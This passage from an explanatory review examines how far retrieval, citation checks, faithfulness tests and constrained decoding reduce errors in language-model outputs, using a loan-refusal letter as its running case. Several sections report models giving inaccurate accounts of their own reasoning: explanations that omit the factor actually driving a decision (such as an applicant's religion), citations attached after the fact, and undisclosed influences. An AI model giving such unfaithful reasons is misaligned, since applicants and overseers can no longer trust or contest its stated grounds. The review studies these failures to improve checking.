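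The models had the text of the trial reports, so a lack of sources does not explain the shortfall. Support was highest, at 78–80%, for questions about how a trial assigned patients to treatments, and lowest, at 56–59%, for questions about missing data. Liang and colleagues suggest that trial reports describe some of these matters more clearly than others. Some judgements may also have no sentence to quote, because they concern something the report leaves out. Similarly, no line in the applicant's file can be quoted to show that the file doesn't mention her savings.

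Support was only slightly stronger with GPT-5 than with the older GPT-3.5. But when Liang and colleagues set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, its support fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and its accuracy from 89.5% to 77.7%.

A published support rate of 60% reflects the checking system as well as the model that wrote the answers. Measured support fell sharply when the checker received one passage instead of five, and it was lower on most topics when a weaker model acted as judge.

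### Legal research tools since 2024

The best-known test of commercial products dates from spring 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three legal research tools that used retrieval. They registered the questions and their plan in advance so that they could not pick questions by result. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. The hallucination rate was about 17% for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, and 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. GPT-4 without documents hallucinated more often than all three. Only the comparison with Westlaw's tool comes close to testing the same model with and without retrieval, because that tool appeared to run on GPT-4.

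LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was accurate only in the sense that the links generally led to real documents.

The low rate for Ask Practical Law AI is also misleading. The tool refused to answer or omitted the necessary citations on more than 60% of the questions, and more than two in five of its remaining answers were hallucinated. Not answering may be the right behaviour, but it lowers an error rate calculated over all questions, which makes that rate a poor measure of how reliable the tool's answers are.

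The vendors have since changed these products, so *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026), a commentary on the legal research site beSpacific, advises caution with the 2024 results. But it also cites an American appeals court that in April 2026 found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, another Westlaw tool, though one brief is not enough to estimate an error rate.

In a later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians marked answers to 200 questions on US law without knowing who or what had written them. Three specialised legal tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT with web search. A group of lawyers working without AI scored lower. The specialised tools averaged six points more than ChatGPT for the quality of their cited sources. This suggests that, at least for these products, a legal database improved the citations more than the answers.

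Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that the test did not include the market leaders. Vendors could also withdraw before publication. The markers gave partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that one answer in five was hallucinated.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) measured unsupported claims more directly. The study combined two search methods with four models and asked the eight resulting systems 149 questions about the GDPR and 168 about a national civil code. Depending on the system and the law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support. Keyword search with GPT-5 had the lowest rate on the civil code and tied for the lowest on the GDPR. Systems using Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, had the highest rates.

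*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1, since superseded, invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. The article also cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. That count depends on how many people use these tools and how closely courts check, so it cannot show whether the tools are getting worse.

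### Evidence from finance

Published tests are scarcer in finance and hard to find in insurance. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues, 2025) examines an assistant that an investment fund uses to study companies before investing in them. The assistant retrieves 15 passages for each question and passes them to GPT-4, now an old model. Martinon and colleagues loaded 300 documents from an IT consultancy and asked each of 121 questions 20 times, because the answers varied between runs.

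The assistant reproduced its source identifiers correctly in 99% of cases, but human annotators found that 12–20% of sentences, depending on the topic, contained something that did not follow from the cited sources. Almost all the answers contained such sentences. The assistant also answered questions that the researchers had included to test whether it would abstain.

A bank that checked only the identifiers would have thought the system almost perfect. Automated judging by GPT-4o was not much help either, because its verdicts sometimes agreed with the annotators' only slightly more often than chance, and it rated about twice as many answers to IT questions fully relevant as they did. The study had no condition without retrieval, so it measures the errors that remained but not how many retrieval prevented.

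### Where errors enter multi-step research

Newer research systems divide the work among several agents, which are model runs with separate tasks. A searcher extracts or summarises web pages, a researcher combines the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source systems of this kind. They compared each agent's sentences with the material it had received to separate its own mistakes from inherited ones.

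Hallucinations, which the agent's input did not support, were classed separately from three kinds of citation mistake. The agent could rely on input that had no citation, leave the citation out of a sentence, or cite only some of the sources the sentence needed.

Agents that handled one document at a time made few mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of the extracts from single pages were faulty, usually because they left out necessary context. The rate was 62.0% for summaries that covered several pages and 70.8% for the researcher's notes. The model also affected the error rate. Single-page summaries had an error rate of 0.9% in a second system, MS-Agent, but 14.9% in TrajectoryKit, which used a small model throughout.

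The cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's final reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. Hirsch and colleagues attribute 84.7% of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and a common one was a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it.

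The orchestrator's share may be too high because the tracing method works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator and never reaches the invention. The method's results also matched human judgments on only 76% of 50 sentences.

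Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes, and in the other, they told it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to nearly 70%. The standard error of each figure was between three and four percentage points, so chance may explain some of the gain. Still, the finding about single documents is a reason for a lender to pass the policy text and the applicant's records directly to the model that writes the letter, rather than another model's summary of them.

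### Why the results differ

Retrieval can miss the right passage or return a wrong one. When Vollmer and colleagues gave DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline, the judge flagged none of its 50 answers, though with so few answers the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. A legal database is much harder to search than one guideline. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who does not exist. It returned a real opinion by another judge, probably because one of the parties in the case was called William Luther.

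Neither keyword search nor embedding search is always better at reducing unsupported claims. When GPT-5 answered questions on the GDPR, Das and colleagues found unsupported claims in 20.1% of answers after keyword search and 36.2% after embedding search. When Mixtral answered questions on the civil code, the rates were 41.1% after keyword search and 13.7% after embedding search.

A model can also misread the right passage. One of the legal tools tested in 2024 reported that a court had struck down a law, but the court had rejected the defendant's argument for doing so. Both the argument and the rejection were in the source, so a search for matching words would have found support for the error.

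Retrieved passages may conflict, as when one states a general rule and another an exception. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may favour the general rule because that rule appeared more often in its training data. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether an authority supports a legal claim also depends on the authority's jurisdiction, date and current status. A question about one guideline avoids most of these problems.

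Models make more errors on harder questions, even with sources. In the surgeons' first round of ratings, the GPT-5 assistant with the guideline scored 4.46 on easy questions and 3.54 on hard ones. Vals AI found that scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's score did not fall.

Results are mixed for questions with a false premise. An applicant might ask why her three late payments led to her rejection when she has only one, and the system should correct her before it answers. Das and colleagues found high rates of hallucination on such questions when people wrote them by hand. In the 2024 legal test by Magesh and colleagues, the tools were most accurate on them. The scoring may explain part of this, because the test also accepted a refusal to answer if it mentioned that no relevant sources had been found.

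The counting method can change a result more than any of these. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the GDPR, Das and colleagues report that 1.5% of claims were unsupported, but 20.1% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. Both figures describe the same 149 answers, which made about 18 claims each. The 51 unsupported claims fell in 30 answers, half of which had only one.

Das and colleagues also give a stricter count that includes only claims the evidence contradicts. This count should never exceed the broader one, but it does in 5 of the 16 combinations of system and law, so the stricter figures are hard to rely on.

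### Which figures can be compared

| Study | What the rate counts | Rate with sources | Same model without sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vollmer and colleagues | Answers with a false or invented claim | 4% | 42% |
| Magesh and colleagues | Answers with a false claim or a citation that does not support it | 17–33% | Not tested |
| Das and colleagues | Answers with an unsupported claim | 8–48% | Not tested |
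| Martinon and colleagues | Sentences that go beyond their cited sources | 12–20% | Not tested |
| Liang and colleagues | Answers to assessment questions without support | 35–40% | Not tested |
| Windisch and colleagues | Labels that their quotation does not support | 21–52% | Not tested |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences that their citations do not support | 41–93% | Not tested |

Figures within a row are broadly comparable because the same people applied the same definition to the same questions. Only the first row measures a reduction from grounding. Windisch and colleagues also compared two conditions, but they gave the models the abstract in both, so their study measures the effect of asking for a quotation.

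Rates from different rows cannot be used to rank the systems. This applies even to the two legal rows, which look like the closest match because both count whole answers. Magesh and colleagues checked answers by hand against the law itself and included refusals in the total, while Das and colleagues checked claims against the evidence for each question. A true statement with no support would therefore count as an error only in the study by Das and colleagues.

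The tenfold reduction does not transfer to other settings either. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% of questions with its documents, so a tenfold reduction would require an impossible rate of 330% without them.

The guideline benchmark is probably the closest case to writing a refusal letter, because a lender also works from a short authoritative document that it knows contains the relevant rule. But the benchmark included nothing like the applicant's file, from which the model has to copy figures and calculate a ratio.

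## Faithfulness: whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A stated reason or cited source is faithful if the output depended on it. Anyone who has a claim and the cited document can check whether the document supports the claim. They cannot check faithfulness the same way, because it is about how the text or decision was produced, and the finished letter contains no direct evidence of that.

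The refusal letter is still unfaithful after an employee corrects its figures, because it gives the debt ratio as the reason and omits the applicant's short credit history. Even a checker with the scoring record might miss this. The letter could say, "We have refused your application. Your debt ratio of 47% is above our limit of 43%." Both sentences are true, so checking each one separately would find no error, but almost every reader would take the ratio to be the reason for the refusal.

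### Citations attached after the fact

A model can write a fact from memory and then cite a retrieved passage that agrees with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They count a citation as faithful only if the passage was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

Their example is a question about the capital of Germany. One retrieved passage states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that took the answer from the first passage would cite that passage, but a model that learned the answer in training might cite it too, and the two outputs would be identical. A support check can only catch a citation of the nightlife passage.

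A correct but unfaithful citation can give a lender false confidence. Suppose the model gives the debt limit as 43% because that figure is common in its training text, and the lender's policy happens to set the same limit. Every citation of the policy passes the support check. If the lender lowers its limit to 40%, the model may go on writing 43%, because it never took the figure from the policy.

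*ProvenAI* (2026) scores three things separately: whether the answer is correct, whether the citations match the expected sources, and whether removing a source changes the answer or its citations. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone cannot establish faithfulness. It uses activation patching, which alters values inside the model to find which components affect its citations. A lender that rents a commercial model usually can't alter those values, but it can rerun the model on altered inputs. This shows whether the output depends on a source, but not how the model used it.

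### Removing a source

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, give a precise version of the removal test. They ask a model a question and supply information that points to a particular answer. If the model gives that answer, they delete the information, leave the rest of the input unchanged and ask four more times, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. They count the information as influential if the model gives the same answer at most once, and as non-influential if it gives it three or four times. They discard the case if it gives it twice.

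To test the citation for the 43% limit, the lender would delete the policy passage and generate the letter several more times. If the model keeps writing 43%, the figure did not depend on that passage. But if the application form also states the limit, the lender would have to delete both statements together, because deleting the policy passage alone would change nothing even if the model drew on both documents. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) reports a removal test on money-laundering alerts, with scores ranging from 0.39 for a model without retrieval to 0.76 for the full system.

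### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues used a different test on Command R+, a model built to cite retrieved documents. They had it answer real search questions using five Wikipedia passages. They then copied a short cited phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage and asked the question again. The phrase added no new information, so a citation of the altered passage suggested that the model was matching words.

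When they planted the phrase in a passage that the model had judged relevant but not cited, it cited the altered passage 57% of the time. The paper's statement that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness comes from this result. The percentages cover only the 63–70% of reruns in which the original statement reappeared.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) reproduced the original study with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control that the original lacked. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in its input.

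The control is to run the same input without the planted words. A raw rate includes cases in which the model would have cited the passage anyway, so Khan and Bhuyan subtract them:

$$\text{attributable rate}=P(\text{cites passage}\mid\text{planted})-P(\text{cites passage}\mid\text{not planted})$$

Both studies used questions from the same collection, Natural Questions:

| Where the words were planted | Command R+, raw rate | Qwen2.5-7B, attributable rate |
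|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage the answer had not cited | 57% | 14.0% |
| A passage the answer cited for something else | 55% | 13.0% |
| An unrelated passage | 12% | 10.8% |

The gap between 57% and 14% must come from differences between the studies other than the control. For a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, the control rate is zero by design, because deleting the planted words restores the original input and the model, which always picks the most probable token in this test, repeats its original answer. The studies used different models and different rules for choosing the phrase, and Khan and Bhuyan counted all reruns instead of only those in which the statement reappeared.

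The control matters for passages that the answer had already cited for something else. If any citation of such a passage counts, Qwen2.5-7B cited it in 79–90% of reruns with planted words, depending on the dataset, but the control rate was 100%. If only citations attached to the copied claim count, planting raised the rate by 11–20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the copied statement, so their 55% may not include citations for other claims.

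Given the reproduction, 57% is the highest result for one 2024 model in one condition and a poor estimate for citations in general. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on web text. Neither study tested a current frontier model. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, made by further training the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse, though the study could have missed a change smaller than about seven points.

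Both studies measure how easily planted words can move a citation, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. Nor does a moved citation prove that the answer came from memory, because the model may have taken the answer from the article about Ledger and then attached the wrong citation. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages might also cite the altered passage just to follow that instruction, since the passage does contain the words of the claim.

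### When one model decides and explains

A lender could give a language model the whole application and ask for both a decision and the reasons. The lender would then have no list of scored factors to compare with the letter, but it can test a stated reason by changing the fact it relies on, leaving the rest of the file unchanged and running the model again.

Suppose a language model had refused the applicant and given her debt ratio as the reason. Reducing her monthly payments from 2,350 to 2,000 in a test copy of the file lowers the ratio from 47% to 40%. If the model still refuses her, the ratio alone does not explain the decision. If a longer credit history turns the refusal into an approval while the ratio stays at 47%, the letter has omitted a factor that mattered. A high ratio and a short credit history might each be enough for a refusal, in which case changing only one has no effect.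 The lender should also change both together, and compare approval rates over repeated runs.

Changing the reasons a model states cannot reveal every reason it leaves out. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for unstated reasons using pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in one detail, such as the applicant's sex or religion, or the formality of the writing. A factor counted as hidden if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. All seven models had at least one hidden factor, and these factors shifted approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

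One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, and its explanation cited the debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other, which had the same ratio, with the explanation that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Over the whole test, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its explanations cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

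A language model wrote the altered applications, so some pairs may have differed in more than the intended detail. The seven models are also no longer current. But training a model to reason at length may not solve the problem. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of hidden factors in a reasoning model as in a related model without that training.

Newer models also disclose little. Zhou and colleagues added a suggested answer to general-knowledge questions and asked eleven frontier models to end each reply by naming any supplied information they had relied on. When the removal test showed that the suggestion had influenced the answer, nine of the models disclosed it in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5.5 disclosed it in 55%, but also named the suggestion in 23% of the cases where it had made no difference. Its disclosures were therefore correct in 55% of the first kind of case and 77%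 of the second, an average of 66%. No model scored higher, and guessing would score 50%.

These were trivia questions, but a loan file can contain suggestions too. If a branch employee has noted that the applicant "seems risky", a model might refuse her because of the note but give only her debt ratio as the reason.

Training can improve what a model discloses to users if it targets the final answer rather than the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning. It scored 74% there but stayed at 50% in the final answer, which is all the user sees. Training the final statement directly, using results from the removal test, raised its score from 49% to 86%. Disclosure remained weak for notes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an organisation gives a model. A lender might well put its policy there. Zhou and colleagues advise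 organisations to use reruns as well as these statements in high-stakes settings.

Another way to avoid relying on a model's account of itself is to measure how much each item in the file changes the model's prediction. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) does this with SHAP, a method lenders more often apply to scoring models. It measures language models that predict risk from financial data and compares the results with the models' own explanations.

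### When a language model narrates a scoring model

In the invented case a scoring model made the decision, and the language model only had to report it. SHAP can supply the factors by dividing a prediction among them. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ factors, and $v(S)$ the scoring model's average prediction when only the factors in the set $S$ are known. The share of factor $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

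The formula adds the factors one at a time, measures how much adding factor $i$ changes the prediction, and averages that change over every possible order. For example, suppose a scoring model uses only two factors and predicts an average default risk of 20%. The applicant's credit history alone would raise the prediction to 45%, her debt ratio alone would raise it to 30%, and both together raise it to 60%. Credit history adds 25 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its share is 27.5 points. The debt ratio adds 10 or 15, so its share is 12.5. The shares add up to 40 points, which is the difference between her prediction and the average.

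A positive share means that the factor raised the predicted risk, and the sizes of the shares rank the factors by importance. The signs and the ranking both depend on which group the average is taken over, so a lender that uses SHAP has to check that its results are substantially similar to those of the methods in Regulation B's commentary.

The language model can then misreport the factors. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained a scoring model on German loan applications from the 1970s and calculated SHAP values for 100 refused applicants. They had five language models write explanations from each applicant's data and the three factors with the largest shares in either direction. Another language model extracted the facts from each explanation for comparison with the SHAP values. In a manual check, 94 of 100 extractions were completely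 correct.

| Language model | Correct values | Correct direction | Correct rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |

In most errors of direction, the model listed a factor that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusing her. Across this dataset and three others on employment and education, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this with 3% of favourable factors, and the two small models with 51–59%. In the German data, a credit history labelled "critical" lowered the predicted risk, contrary to what the label suggests. GPT-4o-mini never described this factor correctly. An employee proofreading the letter would probably miss the error, because a bad credit history is a familiar reason for refusing a loan.

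The error rate also differed between men and women. GPT-4o-mini tended to rank the applicant's checking account first, regardless of the SHAP values. The account was the top factor for fewer women than men, so the model identified the top factor correctly for 90% of men but only 65% of women.

Some models invented a reason when the three factors gave them none. For a third of the students in one education dataset, all three factors counted in the student's favour, and two models presented some of these factors as weaknesses. A lender can reduce this risk by giving the model the factors that counted most against the applicant, which Regulation B already requires it to disclose, instead of the largest factors in either direction.

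*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a 34-year-old with an income of 92,000 who asked to borrow 92,000. The paper's scoring system predicted a 94% chance of default. The size of the loan was by far the largest factor, but the language model's explanation never mentioned it. Instead, it attributed the prediction to the applicant's age, income and loan purpose, all of which had lowered the predicted risk. The language model was very small, and a single case can't establish an error rate.

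Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks. Every factor in the explanation must be on the list supplied to the model, its direction must match the list, and the largest factor must appear. If an explanation fails a check, the system sends a fixed template instead. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a similar check of each factor's rank, direction and value, but returns the errors to the language model for correction. The third check would catch the missing credit history in the refusal letter. A lender could also have ordinary software insert "length of credit history" from the scoring record, and use the language model only for the rest of the letter.

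These checks rely on a correct list of factors, but two attribution methods can produce different lists. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple formula to the scoring model's predictions for slightly altered versions of an applicant. Across applicants, the methods shared eight of their ten most important factors but ranked them differently. LIME's top factor came eleventh under SHAP. A notice that names only the principal reasons could therefore give different reasons depending on the method used.

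Attributions can also understate a factor that another factor already reflects. In the same credit data, a record of past default ranked sixteenth of seventeen under SHAP, because the scoring model also used a loan grade that already reflected such defaults. A lender that based its letter on those attributions would cite the grade and omit the defaults. If the invented lender's scoring model used a similar grade, the attributions might understate the applicant's short credit history in the same way. "Your loan grade was too low" would probably not satisfy Regulation B either, since a lender cannot just say that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender would need to trace the grade back to the facts that produced it.

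### Justification and causal history

One objection to this testing is that the law requires a valid justification for a decision, not an account of how someone reached it. A loan officer may form a first impression in seconds and work out her reasons afterwards. If the facts are correct and the policy supports a refusal, the applicant has specific reasons to contest, and how the officer actually reached her decision seems irrelevant. On this view, a language model that writes a sound justification after the fact does only what people already do.

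Credit law accepts part of this argument, since a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. But the factors it states must be the ones it used. Regulation B's guidance on its sample forms, which CustomsMobile reproduces, warns lenders against ticking the "closest identifiable factor" on a checklist if it was not the real one. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The second phrase may well be true of the applicant, but it does not describe what the lender considered. The debt ratio in the corrected letter fails for the same reason. It is also an incomplete justification, since nobody has checked whether her savings qualify her for the exception.

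Valid justifications can also conceal unequal treatment. Each of Claude Sonnet 4's two explanations in the religion example might look reasonable on its own. The problem appears only when someone changes the applicant's religion and sees the decision change.

The objection is stronger where a fixed rule settles the outcome. If a benefit must stop when a claimant's income exceeds a limit, a reviewer can compare the two and decide whether the agency was right, however the model arrived at its draft. The refusal in the invented case came from a score, and nobody can find the reasons for a score by reading the policy.

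## Constraint checks on form, references and numbers

Constraint checks use ordinary software to test an output against stated rules. Such software can compare an income with a limit as well as a reviewer can. Many of these checks only look something up or do a sum, so they give the same result every time, whereas a grounding check usually has to interpret a passage to decide whether it supports a claim.

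Constraints differ in what software needs to decide them:

| Constraint | Example from a refusal letter | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The letter gives a reason from a permitted list | The letter and the list |
| Reference | The policy section it cites exists | An index of the policy |
| Value | The number of late payments is right | The applicant's credit report |
| Calculation | The debt ratio is right | The applicant's figures and the formula |

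A form check is the easiest to automate, but it is the weakest test of whether the letter is true. The other checks depend on the accuracy of the data they use. If the credit bureau has wrongly recorded three late payments, a letter that cites three late payments will pass the value check.

### Constrained decoding

A lender can enforce rules of form while the model is still writing, by a technique called constrained decoding. The lender first supplies a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields an output must contain and the values each field may take. Most systems use JSON, a text format made of named fields. The software then goes through four steps for every token:

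1. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, as usual.
2. A parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that could still lead to a valid output.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks the next token from them.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes this use of a parser and notes that the method requires access to the model's probabilities. OpenAI didn't provide that access at the time, but large providers now enforce schemas on their own servers.

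Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula. If $A_t$ is the set of tokens allowed at step $t$, then

$$P_C(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})=\frac{P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})\,\mathbf{1}[x_t\in A_t]}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_{v\in A_t}P(v \mid x_{1:t-1})$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[x_t\in A_t]$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, and $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model gave to allowed tokens.

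Suppose the refusal letter has a "reason" field with three permitted entries: "debt ratio", "credit history" and "late payments". The model assigns a probability of 45% to "debt", 25% to "employment", 15% to "credit", 5% to "late" and 10% to everything else. The allowed tokens total 65%, so after rescaling "debt" has 69%, "credit" 23% and "late" 8%. The invented employment rule can no longer appear in this field, but the false reason is still three times as likely as the true one because the software checks only whether an entry is permitted.

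Nguyen and colleagues prove that this procedure cannot make a correct answer less likely, as long as the schema permits that answer and the prompt, reasoning and expected format stay the same. The new probability of a whole answer is its old probability divided by the product of the $Z_t$ from every step, and no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. If a lender's schema has no entry for a short credit history in its list of reasons, it does not permit the correct answer, and every letter that fits it will give this applicant a false reason.

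Masking can still distort the choice among valid outputs, because it looks only one token ahead. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. The only valid strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1, and the model assigns all 32 possible strings the same probability. Each valid string should therefore have a probability of 1/17. But both 0 and 1 are allowed as the first digit, so the software picks 0 half the time and then has to complete 00000, which gets a probability of 1/2. Each of the other valid strings keeps its original 1/32. This is consistent with the proof, since no valid string is less likely than it was before masking, but the 16 that start with 1 are less likely than they should be.

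In a letter, the same effect could produce a false reason. If the permitted list also contained "employment not verified", a model that began to write "employment under two years" would have to finish with "not verified". Özgü and colleagues reduce the distortion with a small additional model that estimates how likely each allowed token is to lead to a valid output. On database queries and logical formulas, this model brought the probabilities much closer to the correct ones, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with plain masking.

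Enforcement tools also cannot handle some schemas, as *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) found when it tested six tools with 10,000 schemas from real applications.

### Valid form and wrong content

Most models meet a schema without enforcement if the schema is in the prompt. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, had 21 models extract facts from 5,000 sets of text passages. The median model met the schema for 97.5% of the sets, and GPT-5.4 for 99.97%. But the best model got only 83.0% of individual values right, and GPT-5.4 produced a completely correct record in 48.6% of cases.

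The scoring is strict, so "United States" counts as wrong if the reference answer is "American". Reference answers can also be wrong. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports major errors in every benchmark of this kind that it examined. The 21-model test was also run by employees of a company that makes one of the models, though that model came only fifth on text. But some of the errors are clearly real. In one test on a meeting transcript, a model gave a product's target age as "25 to 35" when the speakers had said 15 to 35, an error that no check of form would detect.

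On 115 meeting transcripts, enforcing the schema changed the share of correct values by only −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points for three models. It also did not guarantee a valid record. GPT-5.4's compliance with the schema fell from 86.9% to 80.8%, possibly because some outputs reached the length limit before they were complete.

Several studies have found that asking for a format makes models worse at reasoning. In *The Format Tax* (2026), Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick separate the effect of the request from the effect of masking. They tested six open-weight models on maths, science and logic problems, with answers in four formats. Requesting the format reduced accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking reduced it by another 1.6. Three closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost little or nothing from the request alone. The effect of enforcement was less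 predictable, with no great harm in JSON but a 59-point fall in GPT-5.4 nano's maths score in XML. A lender therefore needs to test the combination of model and format that it will use.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that, with the same prompt and format, constrained decoding did at least as well as free generation. The largest gains came from restricting the values as well as the format, mostly in a word puzzle whose answer has a known number of letters. Requiring the number of late payments to be a whole number is a much weaker constraint, because both one and three would pass.

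The results for very small models look worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had one turn meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid even when the format was only described in the prompt, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the schema was enforced. Almost all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. If the proof by Nguyen and colleagues applies, masking alone cannot explain this drop. The prompt may have differed too, or the schema may have required a layout that the model would not have chosen, such as a different field order.

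Ray's larger test, on three small models, shows a different risk. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share that were both valid and correct changed little, from 12.0% to 11.0%, while the share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. A malformed output causes an error that someone will investigate, but after enforcement the software would accept nearly all of the wrong answers.

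A common remedy is to let the model reason in ordinary prose and put only the result into the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this recovered most of the lost accuracy. Their finding fits a result in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), where GPT-4o-mini wrote a median of 328 tokens when it had to answer through a fixed form and 752 when it could reason first. On hard maths problems, requesting JSON lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 28 points and the stronger GPT-4o's by 12.

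### Checking the finished text

Constrained decoding can apply only rules that software can test on unfinished text. A check after generation can compare distant sentences, look up records and run any calculation. If the text fails, the software can either send it back to the model for repair, or reject it and pass the case to an employee. But each repair needs another run of the model and may not succeed.

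A second language model is a poor choice for checking anything countable. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models repeatedly judge 320 generated human-resources texts against rules such as a 200-word limit. The models repeated their verdicts in over 99% of runs, but the word counts they gave to explain verdicts on length varied. A model might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and approve the text both times. On average, the most common count appeared in only 19% of runs for one type of text and 30% for the other.

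The study measured consistency rather than correctness, and the models it used as judges are no longer current. Both counts could also lead to the right verdict, but a lender that files the judge's explanation as evidence may be filing an invented number. Shergadwala recommends using code to check every rule that code can decide, and keeping model judges for matters such as tone.

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, measured correctness. Their checker, NSVIF, uses a language model to split an instruction into separate constraints. For a constraint such as a word count or a required keyword, the model writes a short program to test it. For a constraint on topic or tone, the model judges the text itself. A solver then combines the results. The researchers compared it with other checkers on 820 texts, of which 429 broke an instruction.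 All the checkers used GPT-4.1:

| Checker | Wrong approvals | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Single model judge | 42.3% | 0.2% |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 5.0% | 21.1% |
| Several model roles that debate | 14.3% | 7.3% |
| NSVIF without code for individual constraints | 9.9% | 6.0% |
| Full NSVIF | 2.8% | 2.2% |

The percentages above are shares of all 820 texts. Of the 429 texts that broke an instruction, the single judge approved 81% and NSVIF approved 5%. Adding code reduced wrong approvals from 9.9% to 2.8% of all texts, although the test favours code because a program can decide most of its constraint types.

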